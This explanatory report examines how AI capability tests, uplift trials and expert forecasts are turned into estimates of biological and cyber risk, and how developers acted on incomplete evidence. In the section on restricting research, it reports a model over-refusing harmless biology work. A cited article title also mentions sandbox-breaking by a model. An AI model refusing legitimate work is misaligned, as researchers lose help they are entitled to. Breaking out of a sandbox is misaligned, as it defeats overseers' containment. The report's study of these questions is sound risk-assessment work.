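The two surveys had different samples, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. The experts in the first survey may have imagined that a model with such a high score would also have many other dangerous abilities. In that case, 1.5% is their estimate of the risk in that imagined scenario, and passing the test isn't enough reason to assign the same risk to a real model.

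Parry and colleagues also asked how the outbreak risk would depend on the results of a future laboratory trial. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of novices completed the core tasks and 1.3% if 50% did, so a tenfold rise in success went with roughly a fourfold rise in risk. In Righetti's calculation, raising only graduates' success elevenfold roughly triples the risk. In both cases, risk rises less than proportionally to success, as one would expect if much of the existing risk comes from people who are already skilled.

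This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the sources are not independent. Righetti helped write the first survey and was a senior author of the Active Site trial. His 11 reviewers, six experts and five skilled forecasters, also read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own numbers. Even so, some gave ranges for the same input that didn't overlap. The median expert thought the scenario would increase expected deaths from 5,000 a year to 7,000, a rise of 2,000, while Righetti estimated a rise of 12,000.

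### The criticism that such assessments neglect intent

*Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2008) argued that assessments of bioterrorism emphasised technology, vulnerabilities and worst cases, and usually gave little or no attention to what real adversaries wanted or were able to do. It accepted that this was partly unavoidable because intelligence about attackers is scarce, but warned that such assessments could become unrealistic and lead to poor policy. It added that even the US government's more sophisticated assessment did not show how worrying bioterrorism was compared with other threats.

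The criticism applies to anyone who cites a U of 2 as proof that AI has doubled the danger. It applies less to Righetti, who includes intent as a separate input. He argues that a simple model with explicit numbers lets people find and debate the assumptions they disagree about, instead of accepting or rejecting an opaque conclusion. His 90% ranges for science graduates show where the uncertainty is.

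| Input | 90% range | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 to 40 million | 4 |
| Laboratory success | 0.1% to 4% | 40 |
| Overcoming practical obstacles | 10% to 70% | 7 |
| Trying in a given year | 0.003 to 0.3 per million | 100 |
| Release causes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 4 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 0.1 to 10 million | 100 |

Laboratory trials can narrow the second range, and red-team exercises, in which people test defences by posing as attackers, could narrow the third. Righetti thinks government agencies with private information may be able to reduce the uncertainty about intent, which the critics of 2008 also wanted assessments to examine.

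Giving explicit numbers doesn't fully answer the criticism, however. A reader may give a guess about intent the same weight as a count of graduates because both appear as figures in the same table, and the guess is hard to correct using the historical record. The chance of 30 years without such an epidemic would be 99% if the true yearly risk were 0.02%, the bottom of Righetti's range for today, and still about 66% if it were 1.4%, the top.

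## Can benchmark scores be fed into a model of cyber risk?

Researchers can convert benchmark scores into estimated losses from cyberattacks, but only by asking experts to guess what each score would mean for real attackers. In the most detailed attempt, researchers estimated that AI raises the risk in seven of nine attack scenarios, but they advise against using the exact numbers. Nobody appears to have tested their predictions against recorded losses.

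Righetti's biological calculation used imagined trial results as its input. Trials are slow and rare, but developers run benchmarks on almost every new model, so a reliable way to convert scores into risk estimates would be very useful. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to build one for cyberattacks. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project and published the paper in December 2025.

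### From a ransomware attack to a yearly loss

The method has six steps. They are easiest to follow for ransomware attacks on small firms, the only scenario in which human experts estimated the effect of AI.

1. **Choose scenarios.** Each scenario combines a type of attacker, target and attack. In this one, about ten experienced criminals with roughly $1 million attack a firm with 75 to 250 employees. They steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom, typically about $100,000.
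2. **Divide the risk into factors.** The four factors are the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. As in the biological calculation, their product is the expected yearly harm. The chance of success is itself a product, with one probability for each category of step, such as getting in, gaining more control and spreading through the network.
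3. **Estimate the baseline.** This is the yearly loss if AI gave attackers no significant help. The figures come from police, security companies and news reports, mostly from the previous two or three years, and one expert reviewed each baseline.
4. **Choose benchmarks.** SaferAI rejected most of the two dozen it considered, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model do the marking. It kept Cybench and BountyBench.
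5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts say how each factor would change if a model could solve a given benchmark task.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Many repetitions give a distribution of possible losses.

The example below shows why the last step can produce large increases. It starts with 200 criminal groups, the number in the experts' discussion, but the other figures are invented. An attack has five steps, and AI raises the chance of success at each from 60% to 70%.

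| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 240 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 7.8% | 16.8% | 2.2 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected yearly loss | $156 million | $666 million | 4.3 |

Losses more than quadruple, although no single factor much more than doubles. Errors multiply in the same way. If AI didn't help with any of the five steps but an expert thought it added ten points to each, the estimated loss would be more than twice as high as it should be.

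### What the nine experts had to judge

Cybench consists of about 40 puzzles from hacking contests. It rates each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench consists of real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. SaferAI used the version in which the model has to find the flaw itself. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank 47 tasks in four different ways and combined the rankings. A cybersecurity expert checked part of the result.

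SaferAI then ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and estimate again. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor, they considered five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time assuming that an AI could solve that task and all easier ones. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. With ten factors, each person made 50 sets of estimates per round.

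The experts' discussion shows that some of these judgements depend on things hacking puzzles don't measure. Some experts thought AI would make little difference to the number of attackers, because the hardest part of joining an established ransomware business is being accepted, not having the technical skill. One such business demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts agreed that AI could save criminals a lot of technical work, but disagreed about whether criminals would use the time to attempt more attacks, which might attract attention.

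They also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. Some argued that a model's abilities used to rise together because they all came from the same general training. Developers now train models more specifically on technical tasks, so a high score on a hacking test may be a weaker sign of other abilities than it once was.

### Results for small-firm ransomware

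The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for every task linked to one factor.

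With only nine experts, one unusual answer can change the average considerably. If eight experts predicted that losses would double and the ninth predicted a fiftyfold rise, the average would be a 7.3-fold rise. The human experts' results were skewed in this direction, and fewer than a quarter of the simulations reached the average loss. Anyone who quotes the average increase should therefore also give the median.

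Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and compared its estimates with these results. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' estimated increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

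For the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, their answers can differ tenfold. The difference might have been larger if both groups had considered the same AI. Because the human experts had judged fewer tasks, SaferAI represented the best models of 2025 by the 11th-easiest Cybench puzzle for them and by the 19th-easiest for the simulated experts. The human experts predicted a larger increase even though they were judging an AI that was weaker on that benchmark.

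### Results for all nine scenarios

Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating experts, supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, which range from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. The finding that AI raises the risk in seven of the nine scenarios therefore depends largely on the model's estimates, although a human expert checked them for implausible values. The model's own Cybench score also helped define the best AI of the time, so it was partly estimating how dangerous a model like itself would be.

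The estimated risk was even higher for an AI that could solve the hardest tasks SaferAI had selected. The factor that contributed most to the increase varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

The two exceptions at the 2025 level were ransomware against large firms and espionage by leading states, where AI appeared to lower the risk. One reason was that the simulated experts thought unreliable tools might slow down skilled attackers. The other was a side effect of the statistics. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose average depends on the lowest value $a$, the most likely value $m$ and the highest value $b$:

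$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose the baseline ransom is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.1 million to $10 million, with an average of $2.35 million. A simulated expert predicts that AI will raise the most likely ransom to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $1.6 million. The average falls to $1.2 million, so AI seems to halve the ransom even though the expert predicted an increase. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical.

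The paper calls its results illustrative and does not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions. It says the results can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. But the problem with the ranges affects some scenarios more than others, so it could also rank the scenarios in the wrong order. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks. The most useful result so far is probably the list of disagreements, because it shows which factors need better evidence.

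### Does solving a task reveal what attackers could do?

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no data connect a benchmark score to any of the four factors. Only the experts' estimates connect them, and that connection has problems even before the experts make a judgement.

One simplification is that SaferAI converts an agent's score into a single hardest task and assumes the agent can solve every easier one. The best agent on BountyBench, which used OpenAI's o3, had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, counting from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and including the 15th would take the total past 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The estimates therefore describe an imaginary AI whose abilities follow the difficulty ranking more closely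 than the real agent's do.

SaferAI also seems to have made a mistake in applying this rule to the human experts' estimates. It chose a task that it ranks 13th in one part of its report and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, SaferAI should have chosen the task ranked third, and the human estimates for 2025 models assume an AI that is too capable.

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving attackers access or money, so SaferAI used the hacking benchmarks instead. Yet the largest increase for 2025 models was in the phishing scenario, where amateurs trick a firm into paying a false invoice. The simulated experts' reason was that AI already helps people write personalised emails and research their targets. That is plausible, but a model can write a convincing email without being able to solve hacking puzzles, so the benchmark score contributes almost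 nothing to the estimate in this scenario.

The model also assumes that an attack succeeds only if every included step does. SaferAI reduces this problem by asking for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. This avoids the error of multiplying separate success rates, which gave far too low a figure for the Active Site trial. One expert argument was that attackers who had reached the last step would already know the network well, so a capable AI would rarely fail there.

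But the model doesn't allow for partial success. If criminals steal a firm's data but fail to encrypt its files, the model counts the attack as a failure, although they could still demand money to keep the data private. Murray and colleagues note that one well-known ransomware group, Cl0p, increasingly relies on data theft alone. Ignoring such attacks understates losses both with and without AI, so the effect on the ratio of the two is unclear.

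The estimates also assume that attackers have full use of the model, without safeguards, and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions make the estimated effect of AI larger. SaferAI justifies the second by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true at first, but it is less convincing for estimates about more capable future models, because defenders would have had time to prepare for them.

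### What happens when models reach the top?

Scores on Cybench rose quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks it attempted later that year. The models of 2026 are much stronger and, judging by Claude Mythos Preview's results on AISI's hardest puzzles, the best can probably solve all or nearly all of Cybench. Scores on BountyBench were further from the maximum, with the best one available to SaferAI at 12.5%. But according to Anthropic, Mythos has found thousands of unknown flaws in real software, so it may come much closer to the maximum on BountyBench too.

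Once a model can solve the hardest selected task on each benchmark, the method gives the same estimate for that model and every better one. The estimate might still serve as a lower limit. This would require the experts to be right about the hardest tasks, but the human experts were most uncertain about those. SaferAI looked for benchmarks that models had not yet saturated, so by that standard it would now need harder benchmarks and a new round of estimates.

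Longer simulations such as AISI's are the obvious replacement, but experts would still have to judge what success in them means for the number of attackers or the size of a ransom.

The estimates can also become wrong while the scores stay the same, because the experts were thinking of the defences of 2025. If firms later use AI to fix their software, an attacker with the same model will succeed less often than the experts predicted.

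### Computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) start from an imagined study of people instead of benchmark scores. They focus on worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves) that destroy or encrypt data. The main obstacle to making one is getting what they call an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software without its users doing anything.

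They asked respondents to suppose that a study had found that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit within three months. They also asked respondents to assume that the AI had no safeguards and that anyone could download it. This question requires a much smaller leap than SaferAI's because the imagined result already concerns what people can do in the hardest part of the attack, but nobody has run the study.

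Their evidence that exploits are the main obstacle comes partly from a leak. In April 2017, hackers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

This is better evidence than an expert's guess, because the attacks followed a real increase in what attackers could do. But Halstead and Righetti attribute the two worms to North Korea and Russia, so the leak provides little evidence that individual hackers would do the same. Halstead and Righetti's evidence about individuals comes mainly from the years before 2005, when weaker security let them release many worms, though most of those worms did not destroy data.

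Only thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered the survey in July and August 2025, and just four experts answered a second round that winter. The table shows the median estimates for 2026. The baseline probabilities are calculated from the increases that Halstead and Righetti report.

| Estimate | Baseline | With the imagined AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage: experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
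| The same: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

The ratios are fairly similar, but the dollar figures are hard to believe. WannaCry and NotPetya together caused about $11 billion of damage, which averages roughly $0.65 billion a year over the 17 years from 2009 to 2025. The experts' baseline is more than 20 times that average. Halstead and Righetti find the baselines for total damage implausible and give more weight to their other estimates, including one for the first major worm only, in which the imagined AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion of damage a year.

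The choice of baseline affects the estimate of added damage more than the differences between the ratios do. If AI multiplies expected damage by 4.5, it adds $52 billion a year to the experts' baseline but only about $2 billion to the historical average. The historical average is very uncertain because it comes from two attacks that used the same leaked exploits.

The exploits alone may not explain the increase, either. Several respondents thought that an AI with this ability would probably also help attackers with more skill. Their 41% is therefore a forecast for a world where AI is much more capable in general. A developer that prevented its model from writing exploits could not assume the risk would fall back to 12%.

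The experts' median forecast for when this AI would arrive was 2031 or 2032, depending on the part of the report, and the superforecasters' was 2029 or 2030. Anthropic has since developed Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits from a set of browser flaws, while an earlier Claude model had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic reported these results itself, and none of the exploits it described met the full definition of an elite exploit. But Halstead and Righetti find it difficult to rule out that a Mythos-level model would meet their condition if anyone could download it without safeguards.

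### What data could test these models?

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, suggest that researchers review a risk model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage that doesn't appear in yearly losses. This check works for very large effects, but ransomware payments fluctuate so much from year to year that a 30% rise caused by AI could easily go unnoticed.

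Total losses also combine the effects of attack and defence. If AI made attackers twice as successful and defenders halved that success again, losses would stay the same, and the prediction about attackers would still be right. To separate the two, researchers need data on each factor:

- how many criminal groups are active, and how many are new
- how many attacks they attempt, including those that fail
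- how far the failed attacks get before defenders stop them
- how much each successful attack costs its victim
- whether the attackers used AI, and for which steps

Criminals don't publicize their failed attacks, and firms often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Security companies and insurers see more of both than the public does. The method paper by Murray and colleagues cites a Google-led study that drew on more than 12,000 incidents involving AI, so useful records exist. But researchers can't learn from attacks that used AI how often similar attacks succeed without it, so they would also need records of attacks without AI over the same period.

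Comparing two kinds of victim would be a stronger test than tracking total losses. SaferAI estimates that AI leads to many more successful ransomware attacks on small firms but only a few more on large ones. Changes such as a police crackdown or a rise in the price of bitcoin would probably affect attacks on both. If attacks on small firms did not grow faster than attacks on large ones as criminals adopted AI, that would count against SaferAI's estimates. Researchers should write down the prediction before they see the data, since they could explain almost any pattern afterwards.

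Worms are too rare for this kind of test. Suppose the experts are right that AI with the imagined ability would raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm from 12% to 41%. The chance of five years without one would then be about 7%, compared with 53% if the yearly chance had stayed at 12%. Five such years would be fairly strong evidence against the forecast, but they would come far too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model.

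The price of elite exploits might give an earlier signal. If AI made them much easier to develop, sellers would face more competition and prices should fall. But buyers would also pay less if software companies had started fixing flaws faster, so a fall in prices would not be conclusive.

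## How should such results be stated and used in policy?

Developers have often strengthened safeguards because they could no longer rule out a danger, without waiting for proof of it. This can be the right decision, since a safeguard with few drawbacks may be worth having even if the model is probably harmless. But people can easily mistake a decision to treat a model as dangerous for a finding that it is. Reports should therefore present the test results separately from the developer's reasons for acting.

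### How developers have acted on incomplete evidence

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards when a model reached a capability threshold, or when Anthropic had not shown that the model was far enough below one. Under this rule, a developer needs evidence of safety to avoid the safeguards, and Anthropic no longer had that evidence. In a passage that Ho and Berg quote, the company concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

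The evidence was mixed. People planning a bioweapon on paper had scored 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as with only the internet. According to The Stack, a technology news site, testers saw substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but the model made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic had run a laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic procedures with or without Claude. The pilot found no uplift, but everyone did so well that AI had little room to help.

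OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run software. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates it "High" in biology and chemistry, a level meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this and called the rating "a precautionary approach".

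The agent's test results were mixed. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it beat the earlier models but not the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. That comparison overstates the general difference between the two models, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually failed.

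Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with the agent. They thought it could help people considerably, especially those with laboratory experience, but found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months. None of the biological tests that OpenAI lists compared people with and without the agent.

OpenAI mainly argued that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, so several small improvements could together move a model past it. This is a good reason to measure the total change over several releases, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 a few weeks later. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

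In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. In September, it named Astra its first model at that level. The rating looked cautious because Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets that month, but Astra's success in AISI's hardened simulation in December supported the rating.

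Anthropic now has two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for developing new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said the company would "treat" the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic's reason was that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Any mistake in the judgement of Mythos 5.1 would therefore carry over to Opus 5.5. Outside reviewers had criticised that earlier judgement for relying on few experts.

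The definition of CB-2 has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes in company policies, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but "below CB-2" may not mean the same thing before and after the change.

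In November, Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. In its trials, teams used the model on two research problems, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because outsiders can't tell whether the developer applied a threshold consistently if nobody knows which result would cross it.

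More recently, Anthropic took a precaution that does not depend on a test result. It has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safety and security. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident prompted the delay.

"Cannot rule out" is a weak statement, since it is true whether the probability of danger is 1% or 60%. Policymakers deciding how much to spend on a precaution need at least a rough probability.

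### Why act before there is proof?

SecureBio argues that people who wait for better evidence rarely consider the harm that waiting could cause. It expects the first people who misuse AI for a biological attack to be almost capable of one already, so an attack could kill many people and AI's role could still be unproven. It concludes that decisions about biological risk have to be made with more uncertainty than drug approvals.

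A short calculation shows when this reasoning works. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, and H the extra harm it would cause each year if it were dangerous and had no safeguards. Safeguards prevent a share r of that harm and cost C a year. They are worth having if

$$p \times r \times H > C$$

Suppose H is $100 billion a year, which is about what Righetti estimated for an AI that enabled an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make an influenza virus. If safeguards prevent half of the harm and cost $1 billion a year, they break even when p is 2%. If evaluators put p at 17%, the model is probably harmless, but the safeguards still prevent $8.5 billion of expected harm a year.

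The table changes one input at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | Extra harm (H) | Share prevented (r) | Cost (C) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $100 billion | 50% | $1 billion | 2% |
| Safeguards block much more useful work | $100 billion | 50% | $10 billion | 20% |
| Attackers can get an equally good model without safeguards | $100 billion | 1% | $1 billion | 100% |
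| The model would add little harm | $1 billion | 50% | $1 billion | Never worthwhile |

In the third case, the safeguards' benefits only just outweigh their drawbacks even if the model is certainly dangerous, because attackers would use the other model. A developer therefore can't justify a precaution from its own test results alone, and also has to consider which other models people can use.

The calculation can justify almost any restriction if someone assumes a large enough H. Righetti's figure depends heavily on guesses, such as how many more people would attempt an attack. If H were a tenth as large, the break-even probability in the starting example would rise from 2% to 20%. A developer that uses this calculation to defend a restriction should publish its estimate of H and explain where it came from.

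### The case against restricting useful research

Safeguards in biology have already denied researchers a lot of access to AI models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic reduced the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% in August because the model had been blocking too much harmless work. The model continued to block research in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can be used for good or harm.

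A further reduction followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If Fable 5.1 had kept the August level, the two changes together removed about 91% of the original blocks:

$$1 - 0.15 \times 0.60 = 0.91$$

Anthropic says the safeguards in version 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. If the August change was equally safe, most of the original blocks had prevented little or no misuse. But the company is judging its own safeguards, and a failure might not show up for some time.

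Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. This hinders researchers less than it otherwise would, because Anthropic's less restricted Opus 5 answers the biology requests that Fable blocks, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos, the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. Researchers without an established institution may find it harder to qualify for Mythos.

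Broad restrictions could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Chan and colleagues note that researchers used AI models of proteins during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. Suppose broad restrictions delay by one month a vaccine that would save 12,000 lives a year. The delay would then lead to 1,000 deaths. Suppose also that a dangerous model would cause 12,000 extra deaths a year and that the restrictions would prevent half of them. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the restrictions would save an expected 6,000 × p lives in that year, which is 120 if p is 2% and 1,020 if p is 17%. On these assumptions, the restrictions do more harm than good unless p is at least about 17%.

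Safeguards may also prevent less harm than developers hope. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses and recovered modest ability. They also cite a survey in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. But these are specialised tools, and a novice might still need a chatbot to understand and use them.

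This objection is much stronger against broad, permanent restrictions than against narrow, temporary ones. Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards to stop long sequences of help with weapons work, not answers to single factual questions. It also said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. A fixed review date would be better, because a developer has little reason to revisit a precaution that looks responsible and mainly burdens other people.

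### Regular trials, with safeguards ready

In his METR post arguing for regular laboratory trials, Righetti warns that developers need months to build reliable safeguards. If they start only after a trial shows a danger, they must either delay a release or leave people unprotected. He therefore wants them to build and use safeguards early, while mistakes do less harm, and to reduce false alarms as they learn. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began this work although its newest model at the time did not require the protections.

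Trials could be well worth paying for when safeguards are expensive. In the starting example, with a p of 5%, safeguards prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year and cost $1 billion, so a developer should use them. But there is a 95% chance that they are unnecessary. A perfect test would show whether they are needed, which would save $0.95 billion a year on average. An imperfect trial costing $6 million would pay for itself within a year if it delivered even 1% of that value.

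A test can't inform policy if every possible result would lead to the same decision. Righetti recommends thinking in advance about which results would trigger stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might promise to keep those safeguards unless a trial's 95% interval excluded a gain of ten percentage points. The Active Site trial would have met that condition, since its upper limit was a gain of 6.9 points. But it tested novices with mid-2025 models, so the rule should also specify which users and models it covers.

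Trials quickly become outdated. Righetti suggests that when policymakers need constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models appear. Several companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run it. This would give earlier warning of a large change.

### Thresholds in expected harm

Most developers' thresholds describe what a model could help someone do. Vaccaro and colleagues found that companies word these thresholds differently and test them in incompatible ways. OpenAI refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices, whereas Anthropic asks whether a model would "significantly help" someone deploy a weapon. "Significantly" could mean a 20% improvement or a fivefold one.

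A threshold in expected deaths or dollars would give everyone the same unit. It would also account for factors that a capability threshold leaves out, such as who can use the model. Two equally capable models pose very different risks if only vetted laboratories can use one and anyone can download the other. Policymakers could also compare the expected harm directly with the cost of preventing it.

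Other industries use thresholds of this kind. US nuclear regulators, for example, use a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. But engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable records of would-be bioterrorists. Righetti's 90% range for today's yearly probability of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. If a regulator set a limit of 0.5%, a developer could get an estimate above or below it by choosing different plausible assumptions.

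A more workable approach is to use expected harm once, in public, to set a capability threshold, and then test models against that threshold. Suppose a government decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. Righetti calculates that a ten-point rise in graduates' laboratory success adds about 0.31 points if nothing else changes, so the limit corresponds to a rise of about three points in laboratory success.

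Detecting such a small rise, from 6.6% to 9.6%, would take about 1,000 people in each group, by the formula used earlier for the Active Site trial. This would cost roughly $25 million at that trial's cost per person, although a larger trial would probably cost less per person. If a government is unwilling to pay for such a trial, it has to choose a looser limit, accept weaker evidence or require safeguards without running one.

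The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, combines the two kinds of threshold. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. For each major risk, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, developers that sign must describe scenarios in which harm could occur, then model the risk with state-of-the-art methods and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

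The code allows these estimates to be numerical or descriptive. It requires developers to define acceptable risk in terms of model capabilities and lets them add risk estimates, so they can comply without giving a yearly probability. Developers must send the EU's AI Office a full report on each model, but the public may see only a summary. The code therefore makes developers think through the inferences from a test to a harm, but it doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check them. Paskov and colleagues note that two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require public reporting of safety evaluations.

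### Matching claims to evidence

The table lists claims that people base on tests with invented scenarios, ordered from easiest to hardest to support. The suggested wording uses figures from earlier examples and studies.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism occurs in this test | Repeated runs, with a control that removes something necessary | "The model reached the dangerous conclusion in 62% of complete worlds and 3% of incomplete ones." |
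| The model has the capability | Good elicitation, checks for leaked answers and more than one kind of test | "The model solved 73% of our hardest hacking puzzles. Users with more time might get more out of it." |
| AI helps people with the stand-in task | A randomised trial with a realistic comparison group | "We estimate that novices succeed 1.4 times as often with AI. The data fit anything from 0.7 to 2.6 times." |
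| AI would help with the target task | Studies showing that results on one safe task predict results on others | "We expect some of this gain to carry over, because the tasks share these steps. Nobody has measured how much." |
| More attacks would succeed | Evidence about who attempts attacks, what stops them and how they use AI | "AI could help attackers similar to our participants. We don't know how many there are." |
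| Annual risk rises by this much | A risk model with a range for every input, checked against past attacks where possible | "Under these assumptions, the yearly probability rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%." |

People exaggerate when they use evidence for a claim in one row to support a claim in a lower row, for example by writing a headline that presents a high exam score as a rise in the risk of an attack. They are too dismissive when they report "no significant effect" in a small trial as "AI does not help". Reporting the interval guards against this second mistake.

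A developer that acts as a precaution can state its reasons in a few sentences. Here is an invented example:

"Our model answers questions about laboratory problems better than our last one. We have not tested whether novices succeed more often with it. We think there is a 10% to 30% chance that it would give them substantial help. We are adding safeguards because a mistake could kill many people, and we will review them in six months."

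The 10% to 30% range is a judgement, and other experts may disagree with it. But they can say by how much they disagree, which they could not do if the developer had written only that it "cannot rule out" the danger.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can't judge a result from its score alone. A report on a dangerous-capability test should state:

- **The stand-in task** and the parts of the real task that it leaves out. General descriptions are enough where details would help an attacker.
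- **The comparison group** and its tools, including any older AI models.
- **The participants**, including their number, training and experience with AI. Chan and colleagues recommend separate results for each level of expertise, because an average could hide a large gain for one group.
- **The model version** and any changes during the test. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT Agent, the agent stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds. It then scored lower than o3 on the affected questions.
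- **The elicitation**, including tools, number of attempts, treatment of refusals and checks for leaked answers. OpenAI had once reported 43% for o3 on the protocol questions, but the score fell after further work to remove leaked answers.
- **The intervals** and the kinds of chance variation they cover. OpenAI warns that its own mostly cover variation between attempts at the same questions. A model that answers 4 of 10 randomly chosen questions correctly could have a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.
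- **All the outcomes tested**, including those that showed no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues want p-values both with and without correction for multiple tests, because a strict correction can hide a real danger.
- **The threshold**, including its exact wording, the date of its last change and the results that would have crossed it.
- **The untested inferences** between the result and any claim about harm, with the assumption the developer made for each.

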